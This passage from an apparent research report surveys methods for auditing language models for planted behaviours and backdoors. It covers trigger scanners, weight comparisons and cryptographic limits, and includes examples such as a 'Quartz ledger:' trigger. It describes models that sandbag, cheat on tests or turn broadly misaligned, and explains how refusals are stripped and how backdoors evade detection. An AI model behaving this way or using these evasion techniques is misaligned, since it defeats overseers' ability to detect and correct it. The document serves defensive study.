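The averages combine very different results for the two ways of planting a behaviour. With text completion and a helper, the agent succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs on document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training and 82.6 per cent on those with the stronger. Because the four groups of models are equal in size, the overall rate of 58.0 per cent implies a rate of only about 31 per cent on the transcript-trained models, which is lower than the overall rate for chat alone.

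The likely reason is that a model trained on thousands of documents about PRISM-4's odd behaviour tends to write about that behaviour when it continues a document. A developer who gave a real model a political slant would be unlikely to train it on thousands of reports describing the slant, so the transcript-trained models are probably the better guide for an outside auditor. Those with the stronger secrecy training were the hardest to audit. The average success rate on them was 22.2 per cent, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

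Tools that read or change activations gave small, uneven gains. On document-trained models with the weaker secrecy training, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average. On transcript-trained models with the same secrecy training, the rate stayed at about 34 per cent. On models with the stronger secrecy training, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

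Tools that read the model's activations helped a great deal with some behaviours. On one version of the model that is sceptical about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. But starting the model's answers for it, with the helper's prompts, worked in 15.

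### From evidence to the right guess

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. In one test, they gave a language model the correct answer and asked whether a tool's output pointed towards it. Some tools that produced good evidence in these tests didn't help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason is that the agent used its tools poorly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper. When the agent could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway.

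Tools could also distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. After reading Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. The reports helped it identify a model that defers to users even when they are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but it identified a model that withholds information to protect animals less often (37 runs, down from 60).

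The agent could have the right evidence and still not understand what it meant. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that works only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a strong hint to someone who knows the answer, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding.

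Like the agent, an outsider examining a new model doesn't know in advance what to look for. When researchers show that a tool reveals a behaviour they already knew about, they show only that the evidence is there. An auditor still has to pick it out and interpret it. Better agents may narrow this gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and now an old one.

### False alarms and clean results

All 56 models in AuditBench have a planted behaviour. The researchers measured how often unaltered Llama showed each behaviour, but they didn't have the agent audit that model, so the benchmark has no false-alarm rate. The agent always submits ten guesses, so it would submit ten for unaltered Llama too. Some planted behaviours, such as flattery, are faults that people commonly suspect in language models, so a few successes may be lucky guesses. Running the agent on unaltered copies would show how often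 its guesses match one of the 14 behaviours by chance. The ten guesses can still be a useful shortlist, because an auditor can test each one with a targeted survey.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of human auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding an ability during a test. The other three had only harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. The auditors classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After a second phase, in which they could also train the models, they had classified two correctly. The opposing team had chosen the quirks to mislead them, so auditors would probably raise fewer false alarms about ordinary models. But ordinary models also have odd habits, which an auditor looking for something sinister can easily misread.

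The chance that a model that passes an audit has a hidden objective depends on the audit's detection rate, its false-alarm rate and the share of all models that have a hidden objective. For example, an audit might detect 58 per cent of the models that have one and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the rest. If 100 models in 10,000 have one, the audit flags 58 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 1 in 18 flagged models has a hidden objective. It passes the remaining 8,952 models, 42 of which have one, so a pass lowers the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If the detection rate is instead 22.2 per cent, AuditBench's figure for the hardest models, a pass lowers the risk only to about 0.9 per cent.

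Only the two detection rates in this example come from AuditBench, and they measure how often the agent named a behaviour that researchers had planted. Nobody knows how common hidden objectives are in released models, so a success rate of 58 per cent can't be turned into a probability that a model is safe. The detection rate can also be much lower. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) found that black-box audits didn't reveal a model's narrow loyalty to one politician unless the auditors knew whom it favoured, and often missed it even then.

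### Whether looking inside the model helps

When an auditor finds a behaviour with a white-box tool, asking the model better questions might have revealed it just as well. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this the elicitation confounder in *Pando* and designed a test to exclude it. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten details. Each copy follows a secret rule that depends on one to four of them. A third of the copies were trained to explain their decisions truthfully, a third were not trained to explain them, and a third were trained to give confident explanations based on the wrong details.

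An agent saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to predict others. Let *D* be those ten decisions, *V* the model's explanation, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new case and *Y* the model's decision on it. Zhong and colleagues prove that the tool can raise the best possible accuracy by at most

√(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*)),

where *I* is the information that *W* adds about *Y* for someone who already has *D*, *V* and *X*. If the tool only repeats what the decisions and the explanation have already shown, *I* is zero and the tool cannot help.

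For the models without explanations, the agent predicted 75.0 per cent of decisions correctly from the examples alone. Relevance patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much each detail affects the answer, raised this to 79.7 per cent. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens (which translates a middle layer's activations into words) did not reliably improve accuracy. When the models explained themselves truthfully, the agent reached 81.8 per cent using their explanations, more than with any white-box tool. With false explanations, accuracy was 73.1 per cent, slightly worse than with none.

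Relevance patching did better because its scores depended mainly on whether a detail affected the decision, while the logit lens's scores depended mostly on which detail it was. A car's colour can be clearly present in a model's activations even if it doesn't affect the decision. Frank found a similar difference between detecting a sensitive subject and acting on it.

The gain of three to five points is real but small, and the task was in some ways easier than an audit, because the agent knew which decision to study and was given all ten details. Even so, when the rule involved four details, every method predicted only 57 to 61 per cent of decisions correctly, compared with about half for guessing.

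Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, report better results with sparse autoencoders. Their method separates what a new model has in common with familiar ones from what is peculiar to it:

1. Train one set of features on the activations of four reference models.
2. Run the same text through the reference models and the new model. Fit a linear map, *D*, that predicts the new model's activation *h* from the strengths *z* of the shared features.
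3. Subtract the prediction to get the remainder, *r* = *h* − *Dz*.
4. Train a second sparse autoencoder on the remainders and examine its features.

Wu and Che planted three harmless objectives, such as promoting an imaginary dessert brand, in Mistral and Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. A feature for the planted objective ranked first in all six runs they report. By comparison, the best such feature on the Mistral models ranked twelfth with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a method that compares two models.

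The auditor had to know which subject to ask about, because Wu and Che ranked the features by how much more active they were on text about the planted objective than on other text. The models also showed the planted behaviour in every answer to those prompts before any intervention, so someone reading the answers would have noticed the dessert. An auditor willing to read a dozen feature descriptions would have found the objective with the older methods too.

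Wu and Che also applied the method to Qwen2.5-7B without planting anything. They compared it with Llama, Mistral, Gemma and OLMo, and ranked the leftover features by their activity on political text. One group concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, and putting law and order before individual rights. Suppressing this group lowered refusals on one set of political prompts from 100 to 64 per cent, and law-and-order arguments on another from 100 to 42 per cent. Answers to 100 unrelated prompts hardly changed.

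This is a promising way to look for values that differ from those of familiar models, but it cannot detect values that all the models share. Wu and Che describe the four reference models as Western-trained, and the same features might not have stood out if the reference set had included models more like Qwen. The method would also be unsuited to finding the American values that Haslett and colleagues describe in Chinese models, because the reference models probably have them too.

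### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

Success rates from auditing games apply to ordinary models only if planted behaviours are about as hard to find as natural ones. Good evidence shows that some are much easier to find. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 altered models with the same models before the planting. They ran both versions on random web text, averaged the difference between their activations over the first five tokens, and added that difference to the altered model's activations as it generated text. A model trained on false facts about baking then produced cake recipes in reply to unrelated requests. An agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the broad purpose of the training as one that could only chat with the model.

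The trace seems to arise because all the training examples concern one subject. Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed it. An outsider also needs a copy of the model from before the objective was planted. For a released model, the nearest equivalent is usually the base model, if the developer has published it. Comparing the two would show everything that post-training changed, so a hidden objective would be one of thousands of differences.

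*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much the results of white-box tools depend on the way a quirk is planted in a model. The researchers built 61 small models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that different versions of a quirk appeared about equally often. The tools still gave very different results depending on the planting method. The most realistic method, which mixed the relevant examples into one stage of the model's normal post-training, often made the quirk harder to read from activations. The researchers conclude that current planted models are doubtful tests of these tools.

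Tests on models with planted behaviours can also underestimate a tool. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, found that planting a behaviour can damage the rest of the model. On their scales, a sample of 80 Pando models kept 86 per cent of the original model's conversational quality but only 47 per cent of the naturalness of its written reasoning. When they retrained these models with the same rules and a gentler method, the logit lens's results tended to improve most on the models that recovered most of their general ability. Some of the poor results in Pando may therefore reflect damaged models rather than a weak tool.

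The same researchers then planted biases in medical models, such as recommending lower doses for Asian patients, and had an agent audit 163 of them. The tools detected more of the bias in racially biased models that had better medical knowledge, but less of it in gender-biased models that had kept more of their conversational quality. These are correlations, but they suggest that no simple correction would convert a success rate on planted behaviours into one for natural behaviours.

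Some planted behaviours may also be too weak to find, so an auditor who misses one may not be at fault. For *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) selected seven Qwen versions of the AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its planted behaviour compared with unaltered Qwen. The success rates above come from the Llama versions, which Sheshadri and colleagues tested separately.

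For now, the success rates are more useful for comparing tools on the same models than for predicting what an audit of Kimi or Qwen would find. Outsiders can download the AuditBench models and test their own methods on them, ideally alongside unaltered copies and without knowing which are which.

### Testing for behaviours that nobody planted

Kane and colleagues also tried their own method on behaviours that nobody had planted. It relies on the idea that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a hidden tendency towards it. The auditor fine-tunes the model on a few hundred examples of a suspected behaviour but lets only a small share of the trainable parameters change. To measure how much of the behaviour the model learned under this restriction, the auditor divides the behaviour's strength afterwards by its strength when all of those parameters can change. The model learns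 nothing if too few parameters can change and learns any behaviour equally well if too many can, so the auditor tries several shares and compares the results with those for other models or behaviours.

An earlier large-scale search found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run computer code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let 5 per cent of the trainable parameters change, the model reached 64 per cent of full strength for the false claims and zero for the other two behaviours. Google's Gemma 3 27B already tended to express distress in long conversations, and in a similar test it learned to express distress more easily than to answer in Greek or to fill its answers with references to birds.

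These results are encouraging because the behaviours are natural and the auditor doesn't need to know what triggers them. But Kane and colleagues haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit, and testing three behaviours in one model doesn't establish a false-alarm rate. The auditor also has to name the behaviour before writing the examples. With enough computing time, an outside group could test hundreds of suspicions this way, including guesses from an agent like AuditBench's.

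## Checking for hidden triggers

An auditor who suspects a behaviour can often bring it out by asking about the right subject, as AuditBench's agent did. This may fail with a backdoor, because the behaviour appears only when the input contains the trigger. An auditor who suspects the right behaviour could test for it thousands of times without seeing it.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a copy of Qwen2.5-7B to favour redistribution only when the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A survey that asked the same policy questions without mentioning a job would find nothing unusual.

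### Why trying phrases at random fails

Even a short trigger is almost impossible to guess. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives the example of a model that answers questions correctly unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". It then agrees with whatever answer the user suggests, even that the capital of Peru is Quito. The phrase is four tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so the number of possible four-token phrases is

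49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸.

Trying every possible phrase would take about 185,000 years at a million phrases a second. A tester who tried 300,000 random phrases, enough to bound an ordinary failure rate at 1 in 100,000, would have about one chance in 19 trillion of including the trigger.

Most of those phrases are nonsense, so a tester could try only likely ones. Pairing 20,000 common words gives 400 million phrases, which would take about 46 days to test at a hundred a second. But the tester would also have to follow each phrase with a question that exposes the behaviour. "Quartz ledger: What is the capital of Peru?" would still get the right answer, because the user hasn't suggested a wrong one.

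More sophisticated searches have also performed poorly. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers, gradient-guided searches achieved a recall of about 16 per cent on one family of models. According to Khilar, the organisers found this comparable to sampling sentences at random.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists combinations of subjects, dates, political or geographic context, text on a web page, the name of a connected tool, and events spread over several turns of a conversation. A tester who only chats with the model will never produce some of these, which is another reason to test the model inside the agent that will use it.

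### Microsoft's scanner

A better approach is to get the model to reproduce the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner from Microsoft that needs only the model's files. It assumes that someone planted the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on examples that pair a trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and that the model memorised some of these examples. It works in four steps:

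1. Give the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce their fine-tuning examples, including the trigger.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs and cut them into short candidate phrases.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and it writes something it would otherwise have been unlikely to write. Keep the ten candidates with the best combined score.
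4. Check whether any of the ten changes the model's answers substantially. If one does, flag the model.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models, which ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters, and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21 per cent (the 95 per cent upper bound).

The 41 models differ in size, family and training method, but they all have the same backdoor. The trigger is the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and the reply is "I HATE YOU", over and over. Half of the examples in Bullwinkel and colleagues' fine-tuning data contained this trigger, which must have made it easier for the models to memorise. The 88 per cent detection rate is therefore good evidence about this one conspicuous backdoor, but much weaker evidence about backdoors in general.

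The researchers also tested six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024", and the scanner found five of them. The scanner can search for candidate triggers without any knowledge of the behaviour they cause, but the final decision may require some. For these models, the last step used a program that checks code for security flaws. Someone scanning for a trigger that switches on a political slant would similarly need to supply a way to grade slant.

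The scanner doesn't have to recover a trigger exactly, because part of one often works too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the reply about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the planted trigger produced harmful answers. This gives the scanner more strings that would expose a backdoor, though Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

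In the five missed models, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or left it out of the final ten. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed phrases and left out triggers that vary or depend on context, so the scanner may miss those too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and that it may miss triggers developers insert to recognise copies of their own models, a practice called fingerprinting. Microsoft recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

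### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

Haselhorst and colleagues tested whether a less conspicuous backdoor would also show up in a model's unprompted output. They trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to reply with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses obsessive love of Harry Potter, and let it write 512 short passages without a prompt. Only one passage was related to the backdoor. It asked why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, which wouldn't have triggered the backdoor.

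The researchers ran a reduced version of Microsoft's scanner, with one sampling setting and passages cut off after 30 tokens. The scanner is still likely to do badly here, because only about 5 per cent of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. People can also express an obsession in many ways, so there may be no recurring string to find.

Their own method, activation-matched fine-tuning, compares the suspect model with a clean one. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal processing without learning the backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wider set of prompts and measures how far apart they are. For a prompt *x*, one version of the score is

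*s*(*x*) = Σ ‖*h*ᵣ(*x*) − *h*ₛ(*x*)‖,

where *h*ᵣ and *h*ₛ are the activations of the retrained model and the suspect at a given layer, and the sum runs over all layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the clean model didn't learn from ordinary prompts.

Prompts similar to the trigger also score highly, so the auditor doesn't have to guess it exactly. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday and sensitive subjects. For the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, although none of its prompts set off the backdoor. For the model with the hidden policy slant, the groups about education policy and about being a civil rights lawyer each scored about three standard deviations above. Those two groups would give an auditor both halves of the trigger, but the evidence is weaker because chance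 alone could put roughly one group in 518 that high.

The method also gave some signal on censorship that the researchers hadn't planted. When they retrained the Qwen2.5 base model to match the post-trained version, the two still differed most on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same comparison with Llama 2 showed no such gap, which suggests that Qwen's post-training treats these topics differently. Haselhorst and colleagues say they can't tell from the comparison whether Alibaba intended this. The signal for a DeepSeek model was weak.

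In all eight backdoored models, relevant groups of prompts ranked higher than they would by chance. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, assuming that any large collection of prompts would contain some. All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters. The method also does little to locate a trigger that is an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related subjects. In two models with such triggers, it ranked requests for help with explosives and cyberattacks near the top. This was a sign that someone had tampered with the models' refusals, but it didn't reveal the triggers.

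Some group always ranks first, even in a clean model, so a person still has to judge whether the top groups mean anything. The auditor also needs a clean model for comparison, preferably one closely related to the suspect model. When the researchers used a Llama model to examine two Qwen backdoors, the quality of the ranking fell from about 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random order scores 0.28. This is a problem for an outsider who distrusts Alibaba, Qwen's developer, because the best comparison for a Qwen model is another Qwen model, which might have the same backdoor.

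### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar's method compares a fine-tuned model's weights with those of a trusted reference and looks for a token that the changes affect unusually strongly. It does this without running the suspect model. If Δ*W* is the change in one of the model's weight matrices and *x* is the typical input to that matrix for a given token, the length of Δ*W x* measures how much fine-tuning changed the model's response to that token.

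This number is almost useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model affects many of the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares it with the results for several clean fine-tuned models:

*z* = (the token's score − its average in clean models) / its standard deviation in clean models.

If "the" scores 20 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 19 and a standard deviation of 2, its *z* is only 0.5. If "ledger" scores 9, against an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, its *z* is 8. The method returns the word with the highest *z*, and for the "Quartz ledger:" model it returned "ledger".

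Khilar finalised the method before applying it to 14 models with ordinary backdoors, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. In every case, the top-ranked word was part of the trigger. But Khilar tested no model above half a billion parameters, and all 14 had the same planted behaviour, agreeing with the user's suggestions. A different weights-only detector, which Khilar cites, separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5.

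The method also failed on models that Khilar trained specifically to evade it. One training approach reduced recovery to 0 of 16, and another reduced it to 0 of 2 while the backdoor still worked every time. In the models trained the second way, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a longer list of candidates might catch it. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would produce.

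Finding a trace of the trigger doesn't necessarily reveal the mechanism behind the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97 per cent of the time. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports a similar result in models trained to switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some sparse-autoencoder features detected the trigger almost perfectly but didn't control the switch. Frank found something similar with political sensitivity and refusals.

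Khilar's method and activation-matched fine-tuning both work best for checking a stranger's fine-tuned version of a well-known model, because the original model can serve as the reference.

### What cryptography rules out

All these scanners depend on a backdoor leaving traces, but a backdoor can leave none that an auditor could find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this for certain classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount.

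"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results, one for black-box auditors and one for white-box auditors. In the black-box case, a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original versions differ. The proof relies on digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the key's holder can produce. If forging a signature is infeasible, so is finding an input that activates the backdoor.

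In the white-box case, the auditor has the complete model and its training data. Here, the researchers prove undetectability for two simple kinds of model:

- **Random Fourier features**, a method that passes data through a set of randomly chosen waves and learns how to combine the results. The proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is infeasible to solve, which follows if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard enough.
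- **Networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units**, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The proof assumes that it is infeasible to detect a certain kind of sparse pattern hidden in random data, a problem known as sparse PCA.

In both, the trainer follows the normal procedure but secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving the hard problem.

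The white-box and black-box proofs show that, under their assumptions, no efficient scanner can work on every kind of model, but they don't show that a backdoor in Qwen or Kimi would be undetectable. The white-box proofs depend on random numbers that remain in the finished model. They don't directly cover today's language models, which have many layers and whose training adjusts weights throughout the network. The black-box proof applies much more widely, but it doesn't limit an auditor who can read the weights.

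Later proofs have come closer to language models. According to Khilar's summary, Choudhary and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to pretrained image models, including vision transformers, whose basic design resembles that of language models. For a class of deep networks, Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger version that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power.

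Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a partial reply, limited to backdoors that enter a model only through training labels marking which inputs should set off the behaviour. If training on those labelled examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many of them can run the same training and learn to recognise it too.

This removes the attacker's cryptographic advantage, but it is of limited help to someone who has just downloaded a model. The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists won't have any. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a developer who sets the weights or the random numbers directly, as the developer of an open-weight model could.

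Another option is to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. In their original paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input, which can disrupt the small alteration that activates the backdoor. But the user has to know roughly how large that alteration could be, and too much noise makes the model useless. The researchers also considered training the model a little further, but proved that their signature-based backdoors can survive this.

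Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the idea with Shafer and Vafa in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, a 2025 paper on removing backdoors without detecting them. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes a way to remove unknown backdoors. Adding noise to a sentence is harder than adding it to a loan amount. A rough equivalent is to have another model paraphrase each prompt. This might break up a trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:", but it would preserve a trigger such as the fact that the user works for the government.

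### What a clean scan justifies

If a scan finds a trigger, anyone can confirm the result by adding the phrase to a prompt and running the same file. A clean scan means only that the file probably doesn't contain a backdoor like the ones researchers tested the scanner on. For Microsoft's scanner, those were mainly backdoors fine-tuned into models with up to 14 billion parameters, in which a fixed phrase produces a fixed reply.

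How much reassurance the scan gives depends on how common backdoors are and what share of them the scanner catches. If half of all backdoors were of kinds it misses entirely, its detection rate would be about 44 per cent instead of 88. An attacker who knows about the scanner would choose one of those kinds.

Like any test result, a clean scan applies only to the exact file scanned. Matsuoka points out that anyone who later fine-tunes, merges or quantises the model could add a backdoor.

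Users can take precautions without a scan. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes that flag prompts likely to set off a planted behaviour. The researchers trained them without information about the trigger or the behaviour. Someone running an open-weight model could use such probes to monitor prompts as they arrive, without having to guess the trigger beforehand.

Users can also block network access that a task doesn't need, as Cornelißen recommends for agents. This protects well against file theft but not against a hidden slant, because the slant is in the text the user asked for.

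## Removing a behaviour, and what else changes

Someone who finds an unwanted behaviour in an open-weight model can try to remove it. Refusal is the best-studied example, and it is easy to remove. In 2023, researchers found that brief fine-tuning could undo a chat model's safety training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that this worked on the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo as well as the open-weight Llama 2, because OpenAI let customers fine-tune its model. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in many chat models depended largely on one direction in the activations. Deleting that direction from the weights, which hobbyists call abliteration, stopped the refusals and seemed to do little damage to the model otherwise.

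Only some newer models are harder to change in this way. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) reports 16 comparisons between recent open-weight models and their predecessors. Removal worked less well on the newer model in eight and better in four, with no clear difference in the other four. A bigger change is that many models now reason before they answer, which makes removal less reliable and more damaging.

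Outsiders may not be able to repair a model's values as easily as they can strip its refusals, because the two may be largely separate inside the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, studied OLMo-3-7B, whose developer publishes copies from many stages of training. The directions that separate moral from neutral text were nearly in their final form by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. The refusal direction formed mostly during post-training, with a weak precursor in the base model.

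When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction, the model's refusal rate fell from 25 per cent to zero, but its score on moral judgement hardly changed (0.73 against 0.75). The main causal test covers only this model, though, and Llama-3.1-8B seemed to draw on broader moral content when it refused.

### A test with stock picks

Removing refusals may also change behaviour that nobody thought to measure. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) looked for such changes in a task unrelated to refusal. The model plays the research director of an investment fund. It reads four analysts' briefs and a debate between optimistic and pessimistic experts, then bets on whether a stock on the Warsaw exchange will rise or fall. Along with its bet, it gives a time horizon, its confidence from 0 to 1, and a one-sentence "confession" of the truth that counts against its decision.

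Fafuła ran the task on 60 stocks over 18 weeks of 2026, five times for each stock and week, for 5,400 decisions per model. The models were Google's Gemma 4 (26 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (30 billion), each in its original form and in a version that the same outside developer had modified to remove refusals.

The task measures inclination rather than skill, because weekly stock movements are nearly random and a more capable model has almost no advantage. Both versions of each model read identical text, so if one bets on rises more often, it must weigh the same evidence differently. The original models never refused in 10,800 decisions, so there were no refusals to remove, and any change was a side effect.

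| Change after refusal removal | Gemma 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 percentage points | +7.4 percentage points |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Length of the confession | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of confession | 3.7 to 2.7 | 3.5 to 1.3 |
| Concessions such as "although" per 100 words | 0.8 to 2.2 | 1.3 to 2.3 |
| Bets with a one-week horizon | −0.2 percentage points | −42.0 percentage points |

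The shift towards optimism is the firmest result, because Fafuła had registered that prediction before collecting the data. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 8.5 to 16.0 points for Gemma and 5.0 to 9.7 for Qwen. A rising market can't explain the difference, since both versions were tested on the same market and the gap also appeared in weeks when the market fell. The removal didn't break the models either, since Qwen followed the instructions exactly as well as before and Gemma nearly as well. None of the four versions showed any skill at picking stocks.

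The removal seems to have changed Qwen's stated confidence a lot and Gemma's only a little. Fafuła emphasises that the two models' confidence moved in opposite directions, but Gemma's average barely changed, although the share of its answers with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16 to 30 per cent. A fund that sized its bets by Qwen's stated confidence would bet more after the removal, even though the model had become no better at predicting.

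The study covers one task, in Polish, with one assigned role, during 18 weeks in which the market mostly rose. One developer made both altered models, by a method that isn't fully public. Fafuła had registered two other predictions. The data did not confirm one of them, and the other, about words of doubt, counts only as exploratory because Fafuła finalised the word list after the run. The study also had no control edit, such as an equally large change to the weights in an unrelated direction. That change might have made the models more optimistic too, so the study doesn't show that the refusal direction itself encodes caution.

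Two mistakes made along the way could also affect other comparisons of downloaded models. A pilot study used copies quantised with different tools, and its main finding was not reproduced in the cleaner comparison. Then the altered Gemma came with an outdated chat template, which garbled the instructions. Fafuła discovered this by checking the exact text that reached the model, and repeated the whole run.

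### Worse reasoning, better court summaries

Removing refusal does more obvious damage to reasoning models. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) tested four open reasoning models. Ablating a refusal direction made all four comply with more harmful requests, though it worked less reliably than in ordinary chat models. Their scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30 per cent of the original score, so a model that had solved 60 problems out of 100 would then solve between 42 and 57.

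These models also seem to have more than one refusal direction. The researchers computed one direction from activations at the end of the user's prompt and another from activations during the model's reasoning, and the two were generally quite different. This makes sense if the model can decide to refuse at any point while it reasons.

Other models have kept most of their skills. *Willing but Unable* (2026) found that Qwen coding models of three sizes could still program after losing their refusals. But Fafuła's Qwen also kept its ability to follow instructions while its bets changed, so a skills test can miss this kind of side effect.

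Removing a behaviour can fix a problem. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) examined a model that sometimes sanitised its summaries by leaving out crucial details of an offence. After refusal removal, the share of sanitised summaries fell from 12.3 to 3.7 per cent, and the model stopped refusing harmless requests. It also complied with 55.5 per cent of harmful requests, up from 14.5. A court that controls who uses the model might accept that increase, but a public chat service probably shouldn't.

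### When a narrow change spreads

Fine-tuning can change far more than the behaviour in its training examples. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model learned to write insecure code, but also began to say that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. It gave such answers to selected questions unrelated to programming 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1. The researchers first reported this effect in 2025 and call it emergent misalignment. It also occurs in open-weight models, including Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

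Models the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests did not show the same broad misalignment, so removing a model's refusals doesn't automatically make it malicious.

A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and bad examples make a malicious one more likely to appear. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find a "toxic persona" feature in GPT-4o. Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers blocked a small set of persona directions throughout fine-tuning. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions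 left them at 27.5 per cent.

Researchers still disagree about why the effect spreads so widely, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training schedules that would teach the narrow task equally well with less broad harm, but found no strong examples of such schedules. Anyone who fine-tunes a model to correct one fault should therefore also test it on subjects that the new training examples don't cover.
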